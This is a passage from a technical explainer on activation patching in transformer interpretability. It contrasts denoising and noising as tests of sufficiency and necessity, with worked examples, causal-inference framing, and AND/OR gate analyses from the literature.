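# Denoising and Noising in Activation Patching: Testing Sufficiency and Necessity

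## The two directions of activation patching

Activation patching is a way to find which internal parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, saves some of the values it computes along the way, then runs it on a second input and overwrites the corresponding values with the saved ones. If the output changes, the overwritten part responds to some difference between the two inputs and affects the output. The technique comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) call it a central tool of the field in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*

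A researcher can copy values from a run on an input that produces the behaviour into a run on an input that doesn't, or do the reverse. The two experiments quite often give different results for the same part of a network.

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Attention heads, of which each layer has several, move information between positions, so that a head at the end of a sentence can bring in something about a name ten words earlier. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) work on each position separately, and their hidden units are the model's neurons. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating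 and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is what the attention heads add and $m$ is what the MLP layer adds. At the end, a normalisation step and a linear map turn the last position's vector into one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Higher logits mean higher probabilities for the next token.

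The plus signs in that equation mean that each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so information can reach the output without passing through any given head or MLP layer. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that this gives every component of a transformer a bypass by construction, so when a researcher overwrites one head, the routes around it still carry what they carried before.

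### Prompt pairs and the logit difference

Patching needs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a similar corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the pair "The Colosseum is in" (answer "Rome") and "The Louvre is in" (answer "Paris"). Both prompts are in English and ask where a landmark is. Components that register only these shared features have much the same activations on both prompts, so swapping those activations has little effect. Patching therefore reveals the components that handle the specific landmark.

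Pairing the same clean prompt with a different second prompt changes what patching can locate. Swapping activations with "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate where the model represents the language of the prompt. Swapping between a prompt about the Colosseum's city and one about its country would locate what selects the attribute to recall. But a null result applies only to the difference between the two prompts. If the pair is a sentence about Angela Merkel and the same sentence about Joe Biden, patching will miss any component that represents "this is about a political leader", however much the answer depends on it.

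The most common test case in the literature is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", GPT-2 small (an early OpenAI model with 12 layers and 144 attention heads) predicts "Mary". In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda corrupts this prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Both prompts then need the same mechanism with the names swapped, so the choice of which to call clean is nearly arbitrary. If the second "John" is instead changed to a third name, such as "Charlie", no name repeats and the corrupted run has no indirect object to identify. Nanda finds the two directions easier to think about with this second kind of pair. With either kind, it helps if both prompts have the same number of tokens, so that positions line up.

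Researchers usually measure the behaviour with the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. In *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability library TransformerLens, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and "John" 15.35 on a prompt of this kind. The difference is 2.74, which makes "Mary" about 15 times as probable as "John" (70% against 4.5%). The average difference over eight similar prompts is 3.55.

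The subtraction cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as the effect of components that make a name the likely next token. The logit difference also suits the architecture because components add vectors to the residual stream, and each addition changes the difference by a fixed amount, apart from the effect of normalisation. In contrast, Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

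The logit difference also has a weakness: it can rise only because the wrong answer's logit fell. In the symmetric John/Mary pair, the corrupted run scores about $-x$ and the clean run scores $x$, so a patch that breaks the output and leaves both names with equal logits scores 0, which counts as restoring half the behaviour. Looking at the two logits separately reveals this problem.

### Denoising and noising, step by step

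Denoising copies from clean to corrupted:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the component's activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the score.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches the component, throw away the value it produces, put the saved clean value in its place, and let the run continue.
4. Compare the new score with the one from step 2. The observation is how much of the behaviour has come back.

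Noising copies from corrupted to clean:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the component's activation.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record the score.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, overwriting the component with the saved corrupted value.
4. Compare the new score with the one from step 2. The observation is how much of the behaviour has gone.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether the component is necessary to maintain it.

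In an exploratory study, the researcher repeats the procedure over many components and plots the results. Nanda's worked example is a denoising sweep over the residual stream of GPT-2 small on the John/Mary pair, one layer and one position at a time. In early layers, the clean vector restores the answer only at the position of the name in the second clause, the one token that differs between the two prompts. After a transition around layers 7 and 8, the clean vector at the final position restores it instead. The sweep therefore shows where the information about the repeated name is, but not what the model computes with it.

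Patching a component doesn't affect anything upstream of it, which still comes from the current run's prompt. The network then recomputes everything downstream from the patched value and whatever bypasses the patched component. If head B reads the output of head A, patching A can change B's output too, and the measured effect includes B's response. Patching B leaves A unchanged. Kadu and colleagues stress that when the experimenter patches A, the network still computes B's value. Holding B fixed while A changes takes a second intervention, which they call clamping and which ordinary single-component patching doesn't include.

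A clean activation saved from a late layer comes from a run in which every earlier component was also clean, so it can include the effects of unpatched components.

Experimenters can also choose what to overwrite. A transformer block outputs the entire residual stream, including what earlier layers wrote to it, so replacing that output leaves little of the original run at that position. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) avoids this by patching only what the block adds. Its denoising runs add each block's contribution from the clean run to the block's corrupted input, and its noising runs do the reverse.

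### Four runs and three differences

The two procedures involve four distinct runs between them. The scores in the last column are invented, for a single imaginary attention head.

| Run | Prompt | Head's activation taken from | Logit difference (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | 4.0 |
| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | 0.0 |
| Noised | clean | corrupted | 1.0 |
| Denoised | corrupted | clean | 0.5 |

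Writing $Y$ for the score of a run, three differences summarise the table:

$$T = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

$$N = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{noised}}$$

$$D = Y_{\text{denoised}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

$T$ is the total effect of changing the prompt. The noising effect $N$ is the score lost when only the head is switched to its corrupted value, and the denoising effect $D$ is the score gained when only the head is switched to its clean value. For the invented head, $T = 4.0$, $N = 3.0$ and $D = 0.5$, so the normalised effects are $N/T = 75\%$ and $D/T = 12.5\%$.

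Corrupting this head destroys three quarters of the behaviour, while restoring it brings back an eighth. A researcher who ran only the noising sweep would put the head near the top of the list, but might well leave it off after running only the denoising sweep. The difference between the two effects, $N - D = 2.5$, is the interaction $I$, which measures how much the head's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is clean or corrupted.

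A normalised $D$ of 1 means the patch alone restored the score to the clean level, and a normalised $N$ of 1 means the patch lowered the score to the corrupted level. Most values fall between 0 and 1, but a component that pushes towards the wrong answer can have a negative $N$ or $D$, and a patch that overshoots gives a value above 1.

Published results can be expressed in these terms once each run is identified. Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer on 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family. Their average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single residual-stream vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered an average of 8.7 points, which they call the indirect effect. This gives a $D/T$ of about 47%. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) follows the same procedure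 and reports $D/T$ directly, as a percentage recovery.

Dividing by $T$ makes prompt pairs with different gaps comparable, but the resulting fraction can make an important change look small, so readers also need the raw scores. The astronomy study uses $R^2$, the share of variance that the model's predictions explain, in place of a logit difference, and reports both normalised effects for every block. Noising any single block after the first removes at most 3.6% of the clean-minus-corrupted gap. Yet noising block 2 lowers $R^2$ from 0.931 to 0.892, a drop equal to 62% of what the study calls the multimodal advantage, a much smaller gap that was also of interest in the study.

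Sign conventions also vary. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) subtract the clean score from the noised one, which flips the sign of $N$, and then take the absolute value of the average. A head that helps and a head that does equal harm therefore get the same score.

### Names in use

The two directions have several other names, and authors do not agree on which to use. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) complain in *Causal Abstraction* that inconsistent terms leave readers unsure which technique a paper used.

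| Name | Usual direction | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Denoising | Two senses: any clean-to-corrupted patching, or only the version that makes the corrupted run with Gaussian noise |
| Resample ablation | Noising | Some authors use it for patching in general |
| Interchange intervention | Either | The overwritten run is the "base" and the saved run the "source" |
| Activation patching | Either | Some authors mean denoising only |
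| Natural indirect effect | Depends on the convention | A term from causal mediation analysis |

Meng and colleagues introduced the term "causal tracing" for their Gaussian-noise procedure, and others then used it for any clean-to-corrupted patching. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend dropping the name, but it is still in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats "activation patching", "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms and defines all of them as denoising. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) also reserves "activation patching" for the clean-to-corrupted direction and treats resample ablation as its complement.

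The last row of the table can mislead readers with a background in statistics. In Judea Pearl's original definition, the natural indirect effect corresponds to $D$. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention in which it corresponds to $N$, and $D$ is the "pure" indirect effect.

Zero and mean ablation, which overwrite a component's activation without using a second prompt, are forms of noising. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros in the clean run to see which behavior is lost. Mean ablation does the same with the component's average activation over a dataset. Gaussian-noise corruption, despite its name, is used for denoising. It adds noise to the embeddings of certain input tokens to produce the corrupted run, and the patch then restores clean activations.

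Zero and mean ablation therefore have a rough analogue of $N$ but no matching $D$. No input produces the ablated value, so there is no corrupted run to patch a clean activation into.

We can measure $D$ with Gaussian noise, but the result may differ from what a corrupted prompt would give. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) reran the factual-recall experiment in GPT-2 XL with both kinds of corruption. With Gaussian noise, the effect of restoring MLP layers peaked clearly around layer 16. When they swapped the subject for a similar one (the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum), the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. They suspect that noisy embeddings push the model into states that no real text produces, and they recommend swapping tokens.

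### Where the distinction comes from, and which direction is the default

Researchers used both directions before anyone put much effort into comparing them. Meng and colleagues used denoising in early 2022. Later that year, the researchers who traced the IOI circuit used noising, as did those who developed causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis about a circuit by resampling activations. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resample ablation a common alternative to mean ablation.

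In 2023 Nanda called the two directions "conceptually very different", using the names causal tracing and resample ablation. The fullest statement of the distinction is *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide that Heimersheim and Nanda published in April 2024. It uses the terms "denoising" and "noising" throughout and has become the usual citation for the distinction. According to the guide's forum version, they shared an earlier draft in July 2023 with scholars at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

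Vaidyanathan and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that noising is the default for measuring a component's importance, citing the main work on automated circuit discovery. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the reward models that score text during training, also uses noising by default. Kramár and colleagues chose noising two years earlier but noted that denoising was also widely used.

Denoising still seems to be the default in introductions to activation patching and in studies of factual recall, while noising seems to be the default for ranking components and searching for circuits. Zhang and Nanda define activation patching as denoising, without mentioning noising in the definition. Work on where models store facts mostly follows Meng and colleagues, who used denoising. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) also uses it to find the pathways through which a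 small transformer carries out two copying tasks. Software can determine the direction without the user noticing. The generic patching function in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.patching* takes corrupted tokens and a cache of clean activations as its arguments, so anyone who calls it as documented is measuring $D$.

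## What "sufficient" and "necessary" mean in a patching experiment

In ordinary speech, a sufficient cause is enough by itself and a necessary one is indispensable. Patching results support weaker claims, because each experiment tests a component against one particular background:

- A component is sufficient if its clean activation restores the behaviour in the corrupted run, where the bypass carries corrupted values and everything downstream is free to respond.
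- A component is necessary if its corrupted activation removes the behaviour from the clean run, where the bypass carries clean values and everything downstream is free to respond.

The corrupted run still does some of the computation the task needs. In the Colosseum/Louvre pair, it processes an English sentence about where a landmark is, and the components that detect this work as usual. A component that passes the denoising test can change the answer to "Rome" in a network that was already about to name a city, but it might do nothing if every other component were set to zero.

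The noising result is just as specific to its background, a clean run in which no other component has been disrupted. It doesn't predict how much losing the component would hurt performance if another component had already been disrupted.

Both results also depend on whether downstream components can change in response to the patch. If a head restores the answer through three later heads, holding those three at their corrupted values could reduce the head's $D$ to zero.

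A component can pass either test and fail the other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, on 1,000 IOI pairs whose corrupted prompts repeat no name. Head L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) had the largest $D$, 2.575, but an $N$ of only 0.294. Restoring it alone brings back much of the preference for the right name, but that preference drops only a little when the clean run loses it. Head L5H5 had the second-largest $N$ but a $D$ of only 0.020, so the clean run depends on it even though restoring it alone does almost nothing.

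### Necessity as the insufficiency of the rest

The two tests are linked, but the link goes through the bypass. In the noised run the component has its corrupted value and the bypass carries clean values. An experimenter who started from the corrupted prompt and restored only the bypass would end up with exactly the same run. So the noised run also measures the bypass's own denoising effect:

$$D_{\text{bypass}} = Y_{\text{noised}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

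Subtracting this from the total effect gives

$$T - D_{\text{bypass}} = (Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}) - (Y_{\text{noised}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}) = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{noised}} = N$$

A component is therefore necessary exactly to the extent that the rest of the model is insufficient without it. For the invented head with $T = 4.0$, the noised run scored 1.0, so the clean bypass recovers 1.0 by itself and $N$ is the remaining 3.0.

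The same argument works for the denoised run, which is also the clean run with only the bypass corrupted. This gives $D = T - N_{\text{bypass}}$, so a component is sufficient to the extent that the bypass is unnecessary. For the invented head, corrupting the bypass lowers the metric by 3.5, which leaves a $D$ of 0.5.

These identities also show why neither result implies the other. The formula for $N$ doesn't include the denoised run, so $N$ can be 3.0 whether $D$ is 0 or 4.

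"The rest" has to mean the bypass, not every other component held at its saved clean value. Those saved values include downstream activations that the model computed while the patched component was still clean, so restoring them all would bring the answer back whatever the patched component did.

The distinction seems to matter in *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post that compares candidate circuits in a toy network. The post treats each circuit as a single component and the rest of the network as its environment, then tests both for sufficiency and necessity. A circuit is "complete" if the environment isn't sufficient without it, and "independent" if the environment isn't necessary. If the duality held between circuit and environment, completeness scores would match necessity scores, and independence scores would match sufficiency scores. Several circuits scored perfectly on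 sufficiency and on necessity, but a single circuit scored highest on both completeness and independence. The underlying runs must have differed, presumably because overwriting the whole environment also held fixed the parts of it downstream of the circuit.

### Pearl's two probabilities

Judea Pearl gave necessity and sufficiency separate definitions in 1999, as two probabilities. In the notation of Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, $x$ means that the cause is present and $y$ that the effect occurs, while $x'$ and $y'$ mean that they are absent. A subscript marks an intervention, so $y_x$ means that $y$ would occur if someone set the cause to present. The probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency are

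$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y) \qquad\qquad PS = P(y_x \mid x', y')$$

$PN$ is the probability that the effect would have been absent without the cause, given that both occurred. A court needs this number when someone exposed to a chemical has fallen ill. $PS$ is the probability that the cause would have produced the effect, given that neither occurred. A policymaker needs it to predict what the chemical would do to healthy people who have not yet been exposed.

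For patching, let $x$ mean that the component has its clean value and $y$ that the model gives the right answer. Noising starts with both true and makes $x$ false (written $x'$), so we can estimate $PN$ as the share of prompt pairs on which the answer changes. Denoising starts with both false and makes $x$ true, so we can estimate $PS$ as the share on which the model now gives the right answer. $N$ and $D$ differ from these estimates because they measure how far the score moved rather than whether the answer changed.

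A researcher who patches a network can run it on the same prompt with either value in place and observe both results. Epidemiologists can't observe the same patient both exposed and unexposed, so without further assumptions Tian and Pearl can usually only put bounds on the two probabilities.

Tian and Pearl also define the probability that a cause is both necessary and sufficient, $PNS = P(y_x, y'_{x'})$, and relate the three:

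$$PNS = P(x,y)\,PN + P(x',y')\,PS$$

Suppose noising breaks the answer on 80 of 100 pairs and denoising restores it on 10. Suppose also that the unpatched model is always right on the 100 clean runs and always wrong on the 100 corrupted runs. Pooling all 200 runs gives $PNS = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45$. This average describes neither the clean runs nor the corrupted runs well, which is a reason to report the two results separately.

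The same framework explains the gap. When the cause is independent of how each case would respond to it, as in a randomised trial, $PN = PNS/P(y \mid x)$ and $PS = PNS/P(y' \mid x')$. Both denominators are 1 in the pooled example, so under independence the two probabilities would have to be equal. But the prompt is a confounder. It sets both the component and the bypass, so in an unpatched run a component with its clean value always comes with a clean bypass. $PN$ and $PS$ can therefore differ, because $PN$ describes the component's effect when the bypass is clean and $PS$ describes its effect when the bypass is corrupted.

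### Lewis's counterfactual dependence

Noising is close to a much older test in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes David Lewis's 1973 account, in which an event $e$ causally depends on an event $c$ when $e$ would happen if $c$ did and would not happen if $c$ did not.

These two conditionals look like sufficiency and necessity, but each run leaves only one of them to test. When $c$ and $e$ both actually happened, Lewis's logic makes the first conditional true automatically. This is the case in the clean run, where the component has its clean value and the model gives the right answer. Noising tests the second conditional by removing the clean value. In the corrupted run, neither $c$ nor $e$ happened, so the second conditional is automatically true and denoising tests the first.

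Lewis also excluded "backtracking" counterfactuals, in which a change to the present implies a different past. On his account, if the egg had not been cracked, the cook would still have picked it up. Patching works the same way, since all activations upstream of the patched component keep their values from the current prompt.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has adopted Lewis's theory without enough attention to its problems. One problem is that dependence isn't always transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Ducking depended on the boulder and survival depended on ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, in a network, component A can be necessary for component B's activation, and B for the answer, without A being necessary for the answer.

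A necessity claim therefore has to specify the outcome. Mueller's example is a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. Earlier work had measured effects on the next-token prediction and found a layer-3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but found nothing feeding into it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the outcome. The new circuit included early features that respond to particular numbers, then features for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences.

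### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

A made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows how the two tests can identify different parts of one mechanism. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using only two components. Attention head L0H0, in the first layer, copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". Neuron L1N42, in the next layer, responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt is a pair of random English words.

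| Patched activation | Denoising: clean value in the corrupted run | Noising: corrupted value in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "Nobel" | Neuron gets "Nobel" and a random word; no "Prize" | Neuron gets a random word and "Peace"; "Prize" lost |
| Embedding of "Peace" | Neuron gets a random word and "Peace"; no "Prize" | Neuron gets "Nobel" and a random word; "Prize" lost |
| Output of L0H0 | Neuron gets "Nobel" and a random word; no "Prize" | Neuron gets a random word and "Peace"; "Prize" lost |
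| Output of L1N42 | "Prize" restored | "Prize" lost |

Noising identifies all four activations, while denoising identifies only the neuron. Someone who ran only the denoising sweep might conclude that the neuron recalls the phrase by itself and the attention head has no role.

The neuron succeeds alone because its saved activation comes from the clean run, where L0H0 had already delivered "Nobel" and the embedding of "Peace" was already in place. The neuron's output reflects both, so copying it into the corrupted run also carries over their effects. Late components have this advantage in any denoising sweep, so a high $D$ doesn't mean that the component produced the result without help from earlier ones.

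Whether a component counts as sufficient or necessary also depends on the prompt pair. If the corrupted prompt is "X Peace", where X is a random word, the neuron receives "Peace" in both runs. Restoring L0H0 then supplies the only missing input, so the head becomes sufficient. The embedding of "Peace" is identical in the two runs, so patching it changes nothing and the noising sweep no longer picks it out. This fits Heimersheim and Nanda's advice that a narrower difference between prompts makes denoising more sensitive, which is often needed, and noising less sensitive.

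### Cross-sections and full paths

Path patching makes the contrast sharper by changing what one component passes to another without changing what it passes to the rest. In the corrupted run of the Nobel example, restoring the connections from the embedding of "Nobel" to L0H0 and from the embedding of "Peace" to L1N42 is enough to bring back "Prize". In the clean run, an experimenter can keep "Prize" while corrupting every connection except those two and the one from L0H0 to L1N42.

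The extra connection arises because the network recomputes downstream values. Once L0H0 has the clean "Nobel" embedding, it computes its clean output and passes it to the neuron without any further patch. Denoising therefore only has to restore a cross-section of the circuit, a set of connections that together carry all the relevant information at some stage. In the noising experiment, a corrupted value anywhere along the route replaces the clean value there, so every connection from input to output must stay clean.

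A circuit usually has several cross-sections. The two inputs to L1N42 form one, and the neuron's output forms another. The two positions that Nanda's denoising sweep picked out on the IOI prompts, one in early layers and one in late layers, are cross-sections too. Working out the mechanism that connects them takes further experiments.

Ordinary component patching also doesn't show how a component affects the output. Head A might influence the output only through head B, or it might act on the output directly while B reads A and amplifies the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching whole components can't distinguish these two arrangements. Path patching can, because only the second has a direct connection from A to the output.

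### When a corrupted activation inserts rival information

Patching in a corrupted activation removes information about the actual input and inserts false information. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these effects "deletion" and "spoofing". The false information can lead the model to treat the input as a different one. It can also conflict with what the other components carry and produce later activations unlike any that occurred in training. The behaviour may therefore fail because of what was inserted, whereas the word "necessary" suggests that it fails because something is missing.

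To isolate deletion, Li and Janson replace the component's activation with the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,L\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output with component $A$ set to $a$, and $L$ is the loss between them. Setting $A$ to a constant removes all the information it carried about the input. If another input-independent replacement causes a higher loss, the extra loss must come from spoofing.

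Li and Janson tried this on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the loss with the best constant was 17.7% of the loss with an activation from a random other prompt in the task, so most of the apparent importance was spoofing. When the activation came from a matched prompt, with only the names changed, the figure was 88.9%. Matched prompts seem to remove most of the problem for single components, although the comparison isn't exact because a matched prompt shares words with the original and so preserves some information. For whole circuits, they found a much wider gap even with matched prompts.

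Rival information can also make $N$ larger than $T$. By the duality, this happens when $D_{\text{bypass}}$ is negative, so that a clean bypass with a corrupted component scores worse than the fully corrupted run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a very similar effect in a group of heads. Corrupting the 26 heads of the published IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting just the circuit had the larger effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. (The 3.68 figure isn't quite $T$, since the token embeddings still came from the clean prompt.) Once the circuit was corrupted, the clean activations of the other heads pushed the output towards the wrong name, and corrupting those heads as well raised the logit difference by 1.08.

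An $N/T$ above 1 therefore means that the mixture of clean and corrupted values did worse than corrupted values throughout, not that the component is more than necessary. Denoising has a similar problem because the corrupted bypass also carries competing information. A clean component can supply the right name but have too weak an effect to outweigh the bypass, so a low $D$ doesn't show that the component lacks the relevant information.

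How much this matters depends on the claim. To show that swapping a component's value swaps the answer, the experiment has to insert the rival value. Replacing the component's value with the best constant is a better test of whether the model can do without the component.

### When a patch works through an unused pathway

With denoising, the worry is that the patch might restore the behaviour through a pathway the model never uses on ordinary inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen when a researcher patches one direction within an activation vector and leaves the rest unchanged.

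Their toy network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden units $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$, which equals $x$. Only the third unit passes $x$ to the output. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected, because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant, meaning that it is zero on every input but would affect the output if its value changed.

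Patching from an input of 5 into a run on 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the hidden units to $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output to $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch has the same effect on the output as replacing the third unit, but leaves that unit unchanged. The difference between the inputs shows up in the disconnected unit, and the patch transfers it to the dormant one.

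Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They patched the layer-8 MLP, which earlier circuit work had found to contribute very little, between prompts that list the two names in opposite orders, and measured how much of the logit difference the patch removed. Patching the whole MLP activation removed −8%, meaning it slightly helped the model. But patching a single direction within it, trained for its effect on the output, removed 46.7%. When they took out the part of this direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

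In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They apply the check to the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Without the part that the output weights ignore, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect survives and the correct unit fails the check. Wu and colleagues regard the phenomenon as a fact about the geometry of representations, since activations will normally vary along some directions that the next layer ignores.

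They also doubt the GPT-2 evidence. The learned MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. The original paper had anticipated this objection. Several components often contribute to one signal, and three components that each shifted the logit difference by half would together reliably change the answer.

The reply shows that the check can't settle the matter alone, but it doesn't explain away the odd result that prompted the check. One direction in the MLP had a large effect, while the whole activation had almost none. Both sides could accept that the patch had this effect. They disagree about whether such a patch shows how the model normally does the task, and a sufficiency result doesn't establish that.

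Whole-component patching is safer in one respect because it copies a vector that the component produced on the other prompt, so it can't activate a direction in that component whose value is the same on both prompts. But the next layer still receives a clean component combined with a corrupted bypass, a combination that perhaps no prompt would produce.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study this more general problem in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from the point $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc. They prove that unless the natural region is a box aligned with the axes, some patch of this kind produces a point outside it.

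When a patch moves activations outside their natural region, many claims still hold if the later layers ignore the difference. But they also build a small network that separates two classes, A and B, and add the average difference between the classes to each of two class-B inputs. Both outputs change to class A. For one input, the change happens entirely through a hidden unit that is inactive on every natural input of either class. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produces class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, even though those contexts would not produce C without the patch.

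No researcher can test every context, but Grant and colleagues recommend repeating the patch in several and reporting how far the patched activations move from natural ones. These checks seem most important when researchers have trained a direction for its effect on the output, as Makelov and colleagues did, because the training can find any direction that produces the right answer, including one that works through a pathway the model doesn't otherwise use.

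## AND-like, OR-like and other structures that split the two results

A component's $N$ and $D$ come apart when its effect on the output depends on what the bypass carries. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with logic gates. Suppose components A and B both feed a component C, and only C connects to the output. Let 1 stand for a clean value and 0 for a corrupted one, and let the score equal C's value. An experimenter who patches A gets these scores:

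| How C combines A and B | Clean run (A=1, B=1) | Noised run (A=0, B=1) | Denoised run (A=1, B=0) | Corrupted run (A=0, B=0) | $N$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Even sum | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Patching B gives the same numbers by symmetry. Patching C gives $N = D = 1$ in every row, because nothing bypasses it.

With an AND, the noising sweep finds A, B and C, while the denoising sweep finds only C. With an OR, denoising finds all three and noising finds only C. (The guide's OR example has "denoising" by mistake in the line about noising.) With a sum, the two results always agree, even when the shares are uneven. If A supplies 80% of the score and B 20%, then $N$ and $D$ are both 0.8 for A and both 0.2 for B.

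The label also depends on which prompt the researcher calls clean. Suppose C favours "Mary" only when A and B both have their values from the Mary prompt, and favours "John" otherwise. If the Mary prompt is clean, C is an AND. If the John prompt is clean, C is an OR, because a clean value in either component is enough to produce "John". Switching the clean prompt swaps $N$ and $D$ but doesn't change the weights. A claim that a model contains an AND gate therefore applies to a particular prompt pair.

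### Gates defined on edges

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turn the example into definitions. They treat the network as a graph in which each edge runs from a sender to a receiver:

- In an AND gate, a receiver $B$ has two or more senders and $B = A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge \dots$
- In an OR gate, a receiver $B$ has two or more senders and $B = A_1 \vee A_2 \vee \dots$
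- In an ADDER gate, a receiver $B$ has one or more senders and $B = A_1 + A_2 + \dots$

According to their Corollary 1, noising and denoising both recover complete ADDER gates, but only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates.

The argument takes a gate with two senders whose receiver connects directly to the output. In an AND gate, corrupting either sender switches $B$ off, so noising detects both. Restoring $A_1$ in the corrupted run leaves $A_2$ corrupted and $B$ off, and the same happens with the senders reversed, so denoising detects neither. In an OR gate, corrupting $A_1$ leaves $A_2$ to keep $B$ on, so noising detects neither sender, while restoring either one switches $B$ on. In an ADDER gate, corrupting $A_1$ lowers $B$ from $A_1 + A_2$ to $A_2$, and restoring it raises $B$ from 0 to $A_1$. Both changes are visible. (Some search algorithms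 can still pick up one sender of a gate they would otherwise miss, because they keep each deletion in place while testing the next edge.)

Chen, Yang and colleagues also built the three gates in a one-layer toy transformer with two attention heads. Each head always outputs 1 unless the experimenter sets it to zero, and an activation function $m$ acts on the sum $x$ of the two outputs. The choice of $m$ decides between AND and OR. Writing $\text{ReLU}(z)$ for $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise:

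- $m(x) = \text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ gives 1 only when both heads are on, which is an AND.
- $m(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ gives 1 when at least one head is on, which is an OR.
- $m(x) = \text{ReLU}(x)$ passes the sum through, which is an ADDER.

For the ADDER, the second head's output is raised to 1.5, so the full model outputs 2.5. Switching off the first head lowers the output to 1.5, and switching on the first head alone raises it from 0 to 1, so the first head's $N$ and $D$ are both 1.

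They also use a small mixed circuit, with $B_1 = A_1 \wedge A_2$, $B_2 = A_3 \vee A_4$ and $C = B_1 + B_2$. A noising sweep finds $A_1$ and $A_2$ but misses $A_3$ and $A_4$, and a denoising sweep does the opposite. Both find $B_1$, $B_2$ and $C$, so combining the two sweeps recovers the whole circuit, which neither does alone.

### Why a chain is not an AND

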